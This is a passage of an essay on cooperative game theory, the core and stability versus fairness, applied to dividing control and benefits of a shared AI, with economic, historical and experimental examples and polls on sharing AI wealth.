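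The losses are limited in Ray and Vohra's model because the number of coalitions $k$ satisfies $2^{k-1} < n$, so 193 identical states would form at most eight coalitions. But real states are far from identical, and the model also assumes that a coalition can't change its membership once it has formed.

A treaty could try to prevent departures by requiring the remaining members to abandon all limits on AI if anyone leaves. Ray and Vohra doubt that people would believe such a threat, since carrying it out would hurt those members too. Besides contributing nothing, outsiders could use their AI against the departing group, just as the country in the earlier example could blockade an AI firm.

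### An equal share of the budget

Another approach avoids having to predict what outsiders will do. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, define the core for this setting. With a budget $B$ and $n$ people, a group $S$ can block a spending plan if all its members would prefer something they could buy with

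$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,B$$

Suppose ten people must divide 10 hours of a shared AI's research time. Six care only about malaria research and four only about fusion research. Under majority rule, malaria could get all 10 hours. In the core, the six malaria supporters can claim 6 hours and the four fusion supporters can claim 4, so the only stable plan is that split. In the Lindahl equilibrium, each person has a budget worth one hour. Each malaria supporter contributes a sixth of an hour for each hour of malaria research, and each fusion supporter contributes a quarter of an hour for each hour of fusion research.

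Letting people spend their tenths separately can be wasteful when they share interests. Suppose one project gives half the people 0.6 per unit spent, another gives the other half 0.6, and a third gives everyone 0.4. If each half spends its share of a total budget of 1 on its own project, everyone gets 0.3. If they spend the whole budget on the third project instead, everyone gets 0.4, and neither half can do better with half the budget.

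The equal share $B/n$ is an endowment, although nobody owns a tenth of the research time and no group could really leave with it. If shares depended on taxes, and the six malaria supporters paid 30% of them, malaria would get 3 hours and fusion would get 7. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* makes a similar assumption for harmful options. It uses a Lindahl equilibrium in which each person must "spend" at least $1/n$, which amounts to an equal duty to bear harm.

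People can gain from lying about what they want, even in a large population. In an example from Fain and colleagues, one person gets utility of 1/3 per unit spent on project 1 and 2/3 per unit spent on project 2, another has the opposite preferences, and everyone else is indifferent. If all are honest, the usual rule, which maximises the product of people's utilities, gives each project half the budget. If the first person claims to care only about project 2, that project gets the whole budget, and the person's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The lie works just as well if eight billion people are indifferent. However, the liar must know precisely what others want, and the incentive to lie fades in large populations if people know only roughly how preferences are distributed.

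### Choosing a list of principles

Some decisions about an AI can't be divided among people the way hours can. Suppose 100 people must choose ten principles for it from a longer list, and each person marks the ones they approve of. A group can propose one principle for every ten members, so 30 people can propose any three. They block the chosen ten if each of them approves of more principles among their three than among the ten.

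Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (2026) that a stable list always exists. The question had been open for nearly a decade, and earlier results were approximations. In 2020, Zhihao Jiang and colleagues proved that there is always a list that no group can block unless it is 16 times as large as normally required. This guarantee is empty for a list of ten chosen by 100 voters, because a group would need 160 voters to claim even one principle. Drew Gao and colleagues reduced the factor to 3.651 in 2025, and Jianan Lin and Chenhao Wang reduced it to 2 in 2026.

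In the new proof, each voter has one unit of imaginary money. Voters pay some of it towards chosen principles they approve of, and must keep at least as much as their largest single payment. No chosen principle may receive more than 10 units, and the supporters of any rejected principle must have less than 10 units left between them.

Suppose 30 people all preferred some set of three principles to the chosen ten. For each person, we add up what they paid for any of the three already on the list, plus the amount they kept, counted once for each rejected principle among the three that they approve of. Because they prefer the three, they would gain at least one more approved principle than they would lose. The amount they kept is at least as large as any payment, so each person's sum is at least 1, and the group's total is at least 30. But each principle accounts for at most 10 of that total,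 and a rejected one for less than 10. At least one of the three is a rejected principle, so the total must be less than 30, which means no such group can exist.

Becker and colleagues find a suitable list by choosing principles and payments together, so that each voter's money is spread as evenly as the limits allow. They report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session. They checked the argument themselves, and the proof checker Lean has verified the main existence result.

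The theorem assumes that voters value all the principles they approve of equally. Without that assumption, the core can be empty. Suppose six people choose three principles, so any two people can claim one. Three of them care only about A, B and C, and rank them A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The other three rank D, E and F in the same circular pattern. Any list of three principles includes at most one of A, B and C, or at most one of D, E and F. If it includes only A from the first group's principles, the two people who rank C above A can claim C instead.

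Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, proves a weaker guarantee that covers projects with different costs and values. There is always a plan for which no group can afford an alternative that makes every member better off by at least the most that any single project could be worth. His proof also starts everyone with one unit of money.

### Shares in a trained model

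Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with its owners, such as several hospitals. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, treat the resulting model as a public decision. If $u_i(\theta)$ is the model's value to participant $i$, a group $S$ blocks model $\theta$ if there is another model $\theta'$ such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(\theta') \ge u_i(\theta) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

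and at least one member strictly gains. Suppose one of three hospitals has noisy records, and the shared model serves the other two badly in order to fit them. It is worth 2 to each of those two, and another model would be worth 11. Two thirds of 11 is about 7.3, so the two hospitals can block the shared model.

Chaudhury and colleagues describe a coalition as training a model on its own data, but their formal test lets the coalition choose any model and then reduces that model's value, with larger reductions for smaller groups. A hospital with 90% of the data therefore has no more blocking power than one with 1%, though either could gain power by registering as two participants. They also offer a weighted version, in which the designer chooses the weights. Their training method, which maximises the product of participants' utilities, finds a stable model for some simple types of model but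 only an approximately stable one for neural networks.

Other researchers tie a group's claims more closely to what it contributes. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, divide the payoff from federated learning using the least core, which minimizes the largest shortfall of any coalition. In the earlier vote over one unit of computing time, where the core was empty, the least core gives each of the three people a third. In *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026), each coalition trains its own model, so a group that leaves gets a different model. This setup fits a set of regional AIs better than a single global policy.

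Work on language models and AI policies mostly weighs groups by how many people they contain. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) lets a fraction of the population veto the same fraction of possible policies. A group of 30% can block a policy if there is a set of more than 70% of possible policies that all its members prefer, because the group can veto the rest. The result depends on how policies are measured. If designers counted them individually, they could weaken a group's veto by adding many slight variations of a policy it dislikes. The paper measures volume instead, but that volume still depends on how someone chooses to describe the situations an AI could face and the actions it could take.

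*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives each of $N$ participants control over $1/N$ of the probability with which a system chooses its actions. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) represents a population's opinions in a short list of statements, giving each opinion space in proportion to how many people hold it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to training language models on people's preferences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) ranks AI models so that a cohesive group containing roughly one in $k$ users is represented among the top $k$ models.

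| Work | What a group of 30% is assumed to control |
|---|---|
| Fain and colleagues | 30% of the budget |
| Becker and colleagues | Three places on a list of ten |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Any model, at 30% of its value |
| *Policy Aggregation* | A veto over 30% of policies |
| *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* | 30% of the probability |

An equal share of probability is worth much less when there is only one draw. If 51 people want one policy and 49 want the opposite, a lottery that maximises the product of people's expected utilities, like the one in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, chooses the two policies with probabilities of 51% and 49%. Over thousands of small decisions, both groups would get their way about half the time. But if a single draw sets a permanent limit on an AI's goals, one group gets everything it wanted and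 the other lives permanently under the policy it opposed.

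## Why a stable division can be unfair

Whichever endowments the designers of a shared AI settle on, a division that no coalition can block may seem to need no further defence. The reasoning goes like this:

1. No group could make all its members better off by leaving with what it holds.
2. So no group has a complaint about the division.
3. So the division is fair.

Stability makes a division fair only if each group is entitled to what it holds, and therefore to whatever it could achieve alone. Robert Anderson states this premise explicitly, calling divisions outside the core (the set of stable divisions) unfair only if the starting endowments are equitable. Without this premise, stability shows only that people who object could not do better by leaving.

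A stable division can be unfair even when the initial endowments are just. If two people each own one glove of a pair worth 1, and a single glove is worth nothing, the core includes the division that gives one of them the whole 1. The other can't gain by refusing, but can reasonably complain, because the pair needs both gloves. In a large economy without large owners, this problem nearly disappears, because the core leaves almost nothing to bargain over. The fairness of a stable division then depends almost entirely on the endowments.

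### Slavery that is efficient and stable

Hammond imagines a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum his slaves need to survive. This arrangement is Pareto efficient if the slaves can't gain without some loss to him. Bergstrom's *On the Existence and Optimality of Competitive Equilibrium for a Slave Economy* (1971) shows how to apply the standard theory of competitive equilibrium to an economy in which some people own others.

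Suppose a slave produces 10 units of food a year under compulsion. She needs 3 to live, and her owner takes the other 7. If she were free, she would work shorter hours and produce 8. She may want freedom more than anything, but after feeding herself she could give her owner at most 5 a year, so he refuses to release her. Her slavery is both efficient and stable if the law counts her labour as his endowment, but if the law counts it as hers, she can leave and keep the 8 units she produces.

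Now suppose she would produce 12 units a year if she were free, because free people have better reasons to work well. She could pay her owner 8 and keep 4, and both would gain, so slavery is no longer efficient. But as long as her labour counts as his at the start, every stable division still gives him at least 7 of the 12 units.

Bergstrom asked whether freed slaves in the American South could have earned enough to repay their market price. He found that they often could have, though he calls the evidence spotty. One could then have argued for emancipation on grounds of efficiency, but with the slaves buying their freedom from their owners. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

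An article published by Econlib, an economics website, estimates that American slaves lost about $60 million more than everyone else gained from the extra output slavery produced. But slavery would have been just as wrong if the owners had gained more than the slaves lost.

Voluntary agreement doesn't show that a division is fair either. In *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor*, Conning and Kevane (2005) model a farming economy in which two landlords own 80% of the land and 80 peasant households own the rest. The landlords use no force, but they can refuse to rent plots to peasants who don't also agree to work for them. A peasant may be better off accepting such a contract than refusing it. But the contracts limit what peasants can earn elsewhere, which lets the landlords pay them less than their labour adds to output. Peasants as a class can end up worse off than under competitive markets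 for land and labour.

### A famine that no coalition can block

Standard equilibrium theory leaves out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trade. Coles and Hammond drop this assumption in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1993). In their main example, farmers grow a single crop and differ only in how much land they own. Each tonne requires fixed amounts of land and labour, so once all the land is in use, more workers do not increase the harvest.

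Suppose the model has 100 farmers, who each need 1 tonne of food a year to survive and can each do 2 units of work. Growing a tonne takes 1 unit of land and 1 unit of work. The 120 units of land can produce 120 tonnes, enough for everybody. But 50 farmers own 2.4 units of land each, and the other 50 own none.

Farming all the land takes 120 units of work. The landowners can do 100, and ten landless workers can do the other 20. Since 50 landless people compete for ten jobs, pay falls to 1 tonne a year, the least anyone can live on.

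| Group | People | Tonnes of food for each |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 50 | 2.2 |
| Landless people with work | 10 | 1 |
| Landless people without work | 40 | 0 |

The 40 people without work starve, but they can't block this division. Even if all 50 landless people leave together, they have no land to work. They can't tempt any landowners to join them, because each of them would need at least 1 tonne to live, which is what present workers already get.

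An equal division of 1.2 tonnes each would keep everyone alive, but it isn't stable because the landowners could leave and grow 2 tonnes each on their own land without any help.

The division in which 40 people starve is also Pareto efficient, since feeding one more person would take a tonne from somebody else. Coles and Hammond point out that this is not a market failure in the usual sense, because the markets in their model are perfectly competitive. They also prove, under some additional assumptions, that the core and the competitive equilibria still coincide in a continuum economy where some people don't survive.

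Owning a little land may not be enough to survive. Suppose that 70 farmers own 1.5 units each and 30 own half a unit. The 70 can farm everything by themselves, so wages fall to zero and each of the 30 gets only the half tonne that their land yields. The 30 could keep 15 of themselves alive by pooling their land, but they can't form a blocking coalition to do so, because everyone in a blocking coalition must gain and the other 15 would have to give up the little food they had.

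Labour-saving machines could make matters worse. If they halved the work needed for each tonne in the example of the 50 landowners, and the harvest stayed at 120 tonnes, the landowners would no longer need help with it. They would eat 2.4 tonnes each, and all 50 landless people would starve. People would be in a similar position if an AI economy could run without their work and they owned no part of it, except that AI would probably also raise total output, which would make it easier to support them.

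The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people in real famines often starve because what they own or can earn no longer buys enough food, even if enough exists. By his estimate, Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Critics dispute the harvest figures he relied on. Coles and Hammond acknowledge that their model leaves out how famines develop as prices rise, people abandon their villages, and malnutrition makes them vulnerable to disease.

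Two remedies work in the model. Equal plots of land would let everyone grow 1.2 tonnes, and a tax of five sixths of all land rents would pay for 1 tonne per person and leave each landowner with 1.4. A food subsidy does nothing, because producers' prices rise by the amount of the subsidy and the taxes that pay for it cancel the increase. This result depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour. Both equal plots and the rent tax require somebody to override the landowners' right to leave with all their land and its rent.

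Some people expect private charity to solve the problem. Coles and Hammond reply that each donor can leave the giving to others.

### Should bargaining power count?

Perhaps fairness among people with different aims can only mean an agreement that reflects what each of them could do without it. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite worked out such an agreement in a lecture published in 1955 as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in neighbouring flats with thin walls. Each would most like to play while the other is silent, but Matthew would rather both played than neither, while Luke would rather neither played than both. Braithwaite concluded that Matthew should play on 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's.

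Harsanyi's method, used earlier to measure the threat of a blockade, gives a similar result with simple numbers. Suppose playing alone is worth 10 to whoever plays and nothing to the other. If both play, the evening is worth 2 to Matthew and 0 to Luke. Silence is worth 0 to Matthew and 1 to Luke. Matthew can threaten to play every night, and Luke's best response is to play too, which leaves Matthew ahead by 2. Matthew therefore gets six of every ten evenings and Luke gets four. If Matthew disliked the noise of both playing as much as Luke does, they would get five each.

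John Rawls objected to this use of what he called threat advantage. Matthew gets more evenings because noise bothers him less, which seems to have nothing to do with what he deserves. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes Rawls's later view that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls asked what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own position.

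A defender of Braithwaite can reply that Matthew does know his position, and an arbiter who ignores it may recommend something Matthew has no reason to accept. Rawls could answer that a person can have a reason to hold out for more without having a right to it, so Matthew's threat explains why Luke might give way but doesn't show that Luke ought to.

The economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier both tried to define an acceptable starting point for bargaining. Suppose a strong person could produce 6 units and a weak person 4 if they left each other alone. Instead, the strong one robs the weak one, and they end up with 7 and 1, because attack and defence waste 2. With peace and trade, they could produce 12.

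In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan starts from the distribution that people reach by fighting. If the two then split the gain from peace equally, they get 9 and 3. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier excludes from the bargain anything people gained by making others worse off. He would start from 6 and 4, so splitting the gain equally gives 7 and 5.

Buchanan accepted that the kind of agreement he described might resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive. He was explaining how people could get from conflict to law, and didn't claim that the result was just. Anyone who insists on a better starting point has to explain who will enforce it, and until that is settled, the weak person has 1 instead of 3.

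Gauthier answers that a bargain based on coercion won't last once the coercion stops. After both sides have disarmed, the weak person has no reason to keep making concessions to avoid a threat that has disappeared. This argument from stability supports the fairer starting point, but it is much less convincing if the strong person can rearm quickly and easily. Gauthier's starting point also leaves out people who can't contribute anything to cooperation, as he acknowledged, so someone too disabled to work would have no claim.

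Robert Nozick argued that holdings need no further test of fairness if people acquired them justly and exchanged them freely. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. He becomes far richer than they are, but they chose to give him the money, so it is hard to see who could complain.

Rawls's concern about advantages that build up over time applies here too, since many separately reasonable deals can leave some people with very poor terms for the next one, as with tied labour contracts. Nozick could reply that preventing this would mean constantly interfering with choices people had every right to make.

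However, Nozick's theory doesn't imply that stable divisions are fair. A stable division based on theft is unjust on his view. He also held that nobody may take ownership of something if this leaves others worse off than if it had stayed unowned, and that the owner of the only waterhole in a desert may not charge whatever they like. If the land in the famine example had stayed unowned, all 100 people could have farmed 1.2 units each. The landowners' claims therefore seem to fail Nozick's test, even though the resulting division is stable.

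### When a fair division falls apart

Stability still matters, however. Suppose reformers in the famine example announce an equal division of 1.2 tonnes each but have no control over the land. If the landowners withdraw and farm alone, they get 2 tonnes each, only 0.2 less than before the reform. But the ten landless people who had jobs lose them, so 50 people starve instead of 40. The weak usually suffer most when an arrangement breaks down, because they have the least to fall back on.

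If the reformers had looked for blocking coalitions, they would have seen that the landowners were likely to leave. They could then have secured the land first, or settled for a smaller transfer that the landowners would tolerate. The designers of a shared AI could use the same test to find which states or companies might leave a proposed arrangement, whether or not those members deserve what they hold.

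A stable arrangement is also more likely to last without force, because no group can do better by leaving. It gives each person at least as much as they could get alone, though that is little protection for someone who would starve alone.

We can give both fairness and stability a role by choosing the fairest of the stable divisions. The economist Ken Binmore takes roughly this approach to social norms. In his wider theory, fairness norms help societies choose among arrangements that are already stable. Binmore (2007) argues that the fairness norms people use in daily life share a structure with Rawls's veil of ignorance.

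### The most equal division that coalitions will accept

Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, give a precise rule for combining equality with coalitions' claims. They assume that people believe in equality but act selfishly, so a group will leave if it can do better. They call one division more equal than another if transfers from richer to poorer people would turn the second into the first.

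In one of their examples, three players, here a small, a medium and a large country, can earn different amounts alone and together.

| Coalition | What it can earn | Average per member |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 |
| Large | 8 | 8 |
| Small and medium | 11 | 5.5 |
| Small and large | 12 | 6 |
| Medium and large | 15 | 7.5 |
| All three | 21 | 7 |

Equal shares would be 7 each, but the large country can earn 8 alone. The procedure starts with the coalition that has the highest average, which is the large country by itself, and gives it 8. It then calculates how much the others add to that 8. The medium country adds 7, the small one adds 4, and both together add 13, or 6.5 each. The medium country now has the highest average, so it gets 7, and the small country gets the remaining 6.

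The final division of 6, 7 and 8 is the most equal division in the core. The Shapley value would give the countries about 4.83, 7.33 and 8.83. Dutta and Ray prove that their rule always gives the most equal core division in supermodular games, where the Shapley value is also guaranteed to be stable.

In other games, Dutta and Ray's solution can differ from the core, because they hold a breakaway group to the same egalitarian rule as everyone else. Suppose B and C can each earn 1 alone and 2.2 together. A earns nothing alone but can earn 1.4 with either of them, and all three together earn 2.2. The core is empty. For instance, if B and C get 1.1 each, A can offer B 1.2 to leave and keep 0.2. But the egalitarian rule would give A 0.4 and B 1 from their 1.4, so B has no reason to leave. Dutta and Ray's solution therefore gives B and C 1.1 each and A nothing, which most people would not expect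 from an egalitarian rule.

*Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* (2021) notes that the solution doesn't always exist. For example, the earlier vote in which Kofi had a veto has no such solution. Under Dutta and Ray's rule, no coalition can block a division that gives Kofi more than half of the unit. The closer his share is to half, the more equal the division can be, but his share can never be exactly half, so no division is the most equal.

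Jaffray and Mongin (2003) describe the approach as mixing normative and positive considerations. Equality is the goal, but coalitions' ability to defect limits it. The large country gets 8 because it would otherwise leave, whether or not it has a right to 8.

Another of Dutta and Ray's examples shows how tight these limits can be. Suppose three countries pay for shared safety testing. An amount $y$ of testing costs $y$ and is worth $2\sqrt{y}$ to each country, so their best joint choice is to buy 9 units of testing, which are worth 6 to each country. The countries start with 107, 5 and 2 units of money. They pay 5, 3 and 1 under the egalitarian rule, but would pay 3 each under the Shapley value.

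The richest country would pay 5 whether it started with 7 units or 7 million. Alone, it would spend 1 on a unit of testing worth 2 to it, for a gain of 1. It also gains 1 when it pays 5 for testing worth 6, so it would leave if it had to pay more.

Dutta and Ray, much like Rawls, imagine people agreeing on the rule before anyone knows their own endowment. But these people choose only how to respond to whatever endowments they turn out to have. The three countries end up with 108, 8 and 7, counting both money and the value of the testing. If the 114 units of money had been treated as equally owned at the start, the same rule would have given each country 41.

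## What people accept as a rightful starting share

Dutta and Ray assume that people are selfish egalitarians, while experimenters have observed how people actually divide money or points when some start in stronger positions. Those in strong positions often take less than they could, but they take more if they think they have earned the advantage.

### The owner of the only right shoe

In the earlier vote over computing time, the core gave Kofi everything because he had a veto, while the Shapley value (a player's average contribution over all orders of joining) gave him two thirds. Murnighan and Roth ran the same kind of game with 250 male undergraduates, who took part for course credit, in *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability On Coalition Bargaining* (1980). In each group, one player owned a right shoe and each of the others owned a left shoe. A coalition with a pair could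 sell it for 100 points, so the right-shoe owner needed only one partner. Players kept their roles for ten rounds, and half of the groups could exchange written messages.

| Players in the group | Owner's points in the core | Owner's Shapley value | Owner's average without messages | Owner's average with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 57.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 75.0 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
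| 5 | 100 | 80.0 | 83.2 | 71.8 |
| 6 | 100 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| 7 | 100 | 85.7 | 95.4 | 78.8 |

The Shapley value predicted these averages better than the core did. Only 60 of the 500 agreements gave the owner 99 points or more. But the core predicted well when there were many left-shoe owners who couldn't talk to each other. In seven-person groups without messages, the owner's average reached 99.6 by the tenth round.

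In the first round, the owner received an average of 70.6 points both in groups that could exchange messages and in groups that could not. By the last round, the average had risen to 86.8 without messages but only to 73.4 with them. Left-shoe owners used the messages to organise, as the farm labourers did when they promised to work only as a group. One wrote "It's for our own good!" when urging the others to propose equal shares.

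It is hard to tell from this how much the owners cared about fairness, since an owner might ask for less only to avoid a refusal. Murnighan and Roth also replaced the results of four rounds in which an owner asked for very little, in one case 1 point, because the instructions told players to earn as much as they could. If those owners were being generous, the averages understate how generous owners were.

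The same researchers' earlier three-person study, *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study*, also found results far from the core and close to the Shapley value. The monopolist tended to get less when everyone heard how the winners had divided the payoff.

### Three players of unequal strength

In *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (Nash, Nagel and colleagues, 2012), groups of three people played together for many rounds. Players could transfer their power to one member of the group, who then divided the money. Some players could earn more in pairs than others could. In a single round, the strong player often chose a division close to the Shapley value. But over all rounds, equal shares were the best prediction for about 80% of groups.

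Nash and colleagues attribute this partly to the voting, because players tended to vote out anyone who kept too much. Equal shares might therefore reflect the power that votes gave weaker players rather than a belief that everyone had an equal claim.

Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, used the same ten sets of payoffs without the voting. Their subjects were 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo, who earned about $13 on average. They played in groups of three, and any player could propose a deal to one or both of the others for up to five minutes. In most sessions, players changed groups after every round. All three players together could always earn 120 and a player alone could earn nothing, so the sets differed only in what the pairs could earn.

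Two of the ten games have the same Shapley value but differ in whether a pair can block equal shares. In the first game, the two strongest players can earn 90 without the third, more than the 80 that equal shares would give them. In the second, they can earn only 70.

| | Pairs can earn 90, 70 and 50 | Pairs can earn 70, 50 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50, 40, 30 | 50, 40, 30 |
| Are equal shares in the core? | No | Yes |
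| Groups in which all three agreed | 63 of 120 | 109 of 120 |
| Groups that chose equal shares | 13 | 69 |

When no pair could do better by leaving, most groups chose 40 each, although the strongest player could have held out for more. When a pair could do better, equal shares became rare and almost half of the groups failed to keep all three players together. (Some sessions began with the second game, and equal shares were more common in early rounds, so the pairs' earnings may not explain the whole difference.)

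All three players agreed in 48% of groups in the five games with a non-empty core, compared with 14% in the five games with an empty core. Part of this gap has a simpler cause than the core. In four of the empty-core games, the strongest pair could earn the full 120 on their own, so they gained nothing by including the third player.

The core was much worse at predicting the division itself. In the five games with a non-empty core, only 185 of 600 groups reached a division inside it, and 109 of those were in the one game where equal shares were stable. In the other four games, 76 of 480 groups (16%) reached a division in the core.

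*Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2019) removed bargaining power altogether by asking impartial observers to divide money among other people. The amount to be shared depended on how those people were combined. A mixture of equal shares and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. In both games in the table, an even mixture would give the players 45, 40 and 35. Observers who gain nothing from a division apparently still think people who add more should get somewhat more.

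### Twelve dollars from a coin toss

In an experiment that Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published in 1982, the winner of a coin toss could take $12 and leave the other person with nothing. If the two agreed, they could share $14 instead. The core gives the winner at least $12, and the Shapley value gives the winner $13. But pairs usually split the $14 equally, which left the winner with $5 less than they could have taken without the other person's agreement.

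Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, varied whether a coin toss or a simple game decided who had the advantage, and whether the instructions described the winner as having earned it. Divisions were most unequal when the winner had won the game and had also read that they had earned the position. The sums of money and the right to leave were the same throughout, so the characteristic function didn't change with the reason for the advantage.

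The word "earned" may have told people what the experimenters expected of them. Later researchers tried to remove this pressure with anonymous dictator games, in which one person decides alone how much to give a stranger and not even the experimenter can find out who gave what. When the experimenter simply gave people the money, about 40% still shared some of it. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002), people earned the money first, and with complete anonymity 95% of them kept all of it. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017) reports that the figure was 97% in a version with higher stakes.

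Earning can also work in the recipient's favour, since dictators tend to give much more when the recipient earned the money being divided. The principle that earning gives someone a claim could therefore favour either a chip company or the people whose writing trained the model.

*Justice and Fairness in the Dictator Game* (Schurter and Wilson, 2009) compares four versions of the game and concludes that justice, not fairness, legitimises property rights in it. Hoffman and Spitzer's results fit that distinction, because although a coin toss is a fair procedure, winners treated the advantage it gave them as something to share.

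Dictator games have two important limits as evidence about rightful shares. The recipient can't refuse, so the results show what owners will keep, not what everyone else will accept. Generosity also depends heavily on the options people have. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* calls the distribution of offers highly sensitive to the experimental context. In work by Nicholas Bardsley and John List, which the paper mentions, dictators gave less when they could also take money.

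### Equal shares, merit and luck

Alexander Cappelen and colleagues estimated in 2007 how many people follow each of three fairness rules. They gave 96 students at the Norwegian School of Economics money to invest and randomly assigned each student a high or low rate of return. Pairs of students then proposed how to divide their joint earnings.

Suppose Priya invests 200 kroner and gets back four times as much, while Jonas invests 100 and gets back twice as much. They have 1,000 kroner between them, of which 800 came from Priya's investment.

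| Fairness rule | Estimated share of students | Priya gets | Jonas gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: everyone gets the same | 44% | 500 | 500 |
| Meritocratic: shares follow what each chose to invest | 38% | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian: each keeps what their investment earned | 18% | 800 | 200 |

The researchers had to infer these rules with a statistical model, because students were dividing money they could keep and many took more than they would get under any rule. The sample was small and came from a single business school. Still, the experiment suggests that even people with similar backgrounds can disagree about what someone is entitled to before bargaining starts.

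*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study by some of the same researchers, looked for such differences between countries. It included more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, reached through the 2018 Gallup World Poll. Each participant decided whether to redistribute real money between two workers. The researchers randomly varied whether luck or better work had made one worker richer, and whether redistribution reduced the total. Since the participants were deciding about other people's pay, they had no bargaining power to use and nothing to gain.

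Across the world, the source of inequality affected people's choices much more than the cost of redistribution did. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality from luck is fair. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, while the libertarian and egalitarian views had substantial support in many countries. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing money gained by chance, according to the science news service AlphaGalileo. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* puts Norway and China at opposite ends of the range.

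Views also differ within countries, where richer people tend to be more meritocratic than poorer people (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022, *Attitudes to inequality*). People who share a fairness rule can also disagree about the facts. Two meritocrats would treat Nvidia's fortune differently if one attributed it to skill and the other to luck. Another global study, *Global evidence on the selfish rich inequality hypothesis* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), found more support for redistribution where people believed that the rich had got rich through selfishness.

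This evidence can help the designers of a shared AI predict where resistance might come from. A plan to tax windfall gains from chips might seem obviously fair in Oslo and arbitrary in Beijing. But the evidence doesn't establish which view is right, since a survey of white Southerners in 1850 would probably have found strong support for counting slaves as part of their owners' endowments.

What people accept as a starting share seems to matter morally as well as practically, because a shared AI needs their agreement to be legitimate. But what they accept also depends on what they are used to and what they think they can get, so someone who has never had a share of anything may ask for very little.

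### From forty dollars to a global system

How people share small sums in experiments may not predict how they would share large ones. The largest prize in Cherry and colleagues' experiment was $40. Raising the prize from $10 to $40 made little difference to people who had earned the money anonymously, but few of them gave anything away at either amount. Someone who would share $14 with a stranger might not share a data centre worth billions, and a Norwegian who would equalise the pay of two workers might object to dividing Norway's oil fund among eight billion people.

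The people who decide about large AI holdings also usually act for others. Unlike a student who anonymously gives away $5 in a dictator game, a company director who gave away half the firm's chips would have to answer to shareholders, and a minister would have to answer to voters. Their decisions are also public, and this could make them more generous or simply more careful about how a refusal looks.

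In Murnighan and Roth's experiment, the right-shoe owner did better in larger groups, especially when the other players couldn't communicate. In their earlier study, with seven to twelve players, the owner averaged 89 points, and in the largest groups the owner's share rose even when players could send messages. Billions of users would find it even harder to hold out together, unless unions or governments bargained for them. The equal shares that three students agree on may therefore be a poor guide to what a dominant owner of compute would offer the world.

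### Polls on sharing the gains from AI

Recent American polls cover AI directly, though they measure what people say rather than what they would give up. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults. According to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a public wealth fund, the same fraction as in Bernie Sanders's bill. InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026) reports that support was 64% when respondents learned that Sanders backed the idea.

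The Next Web warns that the wording of such questions can affect the answers. A respondent might think differently about the fund after hearing that it could reduce investment, or that some of the stock belongs to their own pension scheme.

JUST Capital, a non-profit that polls Americans about business, found that 65% think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Agreement was 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. The first choice in nearly every group was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership stakes, share transfers and investment in workers.

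Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, concludes that voters want the government to protect Americans and level the playing field, not to "run the industry or hand out checks." This is the firm's interpretation of its polling, so it doesn't directly contradict JUST Capital's figures. But it suggests that people who say yes to a payment may care more about security, or about restraining powerful companies, than about owning a share of AI.

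None of these results establishes support for equal claims across the world, since Americans answering a poll could easily take "everyone" to mean everyone in America. The people who would gain most from a worldwide payment live in countries these polls didn't cover.
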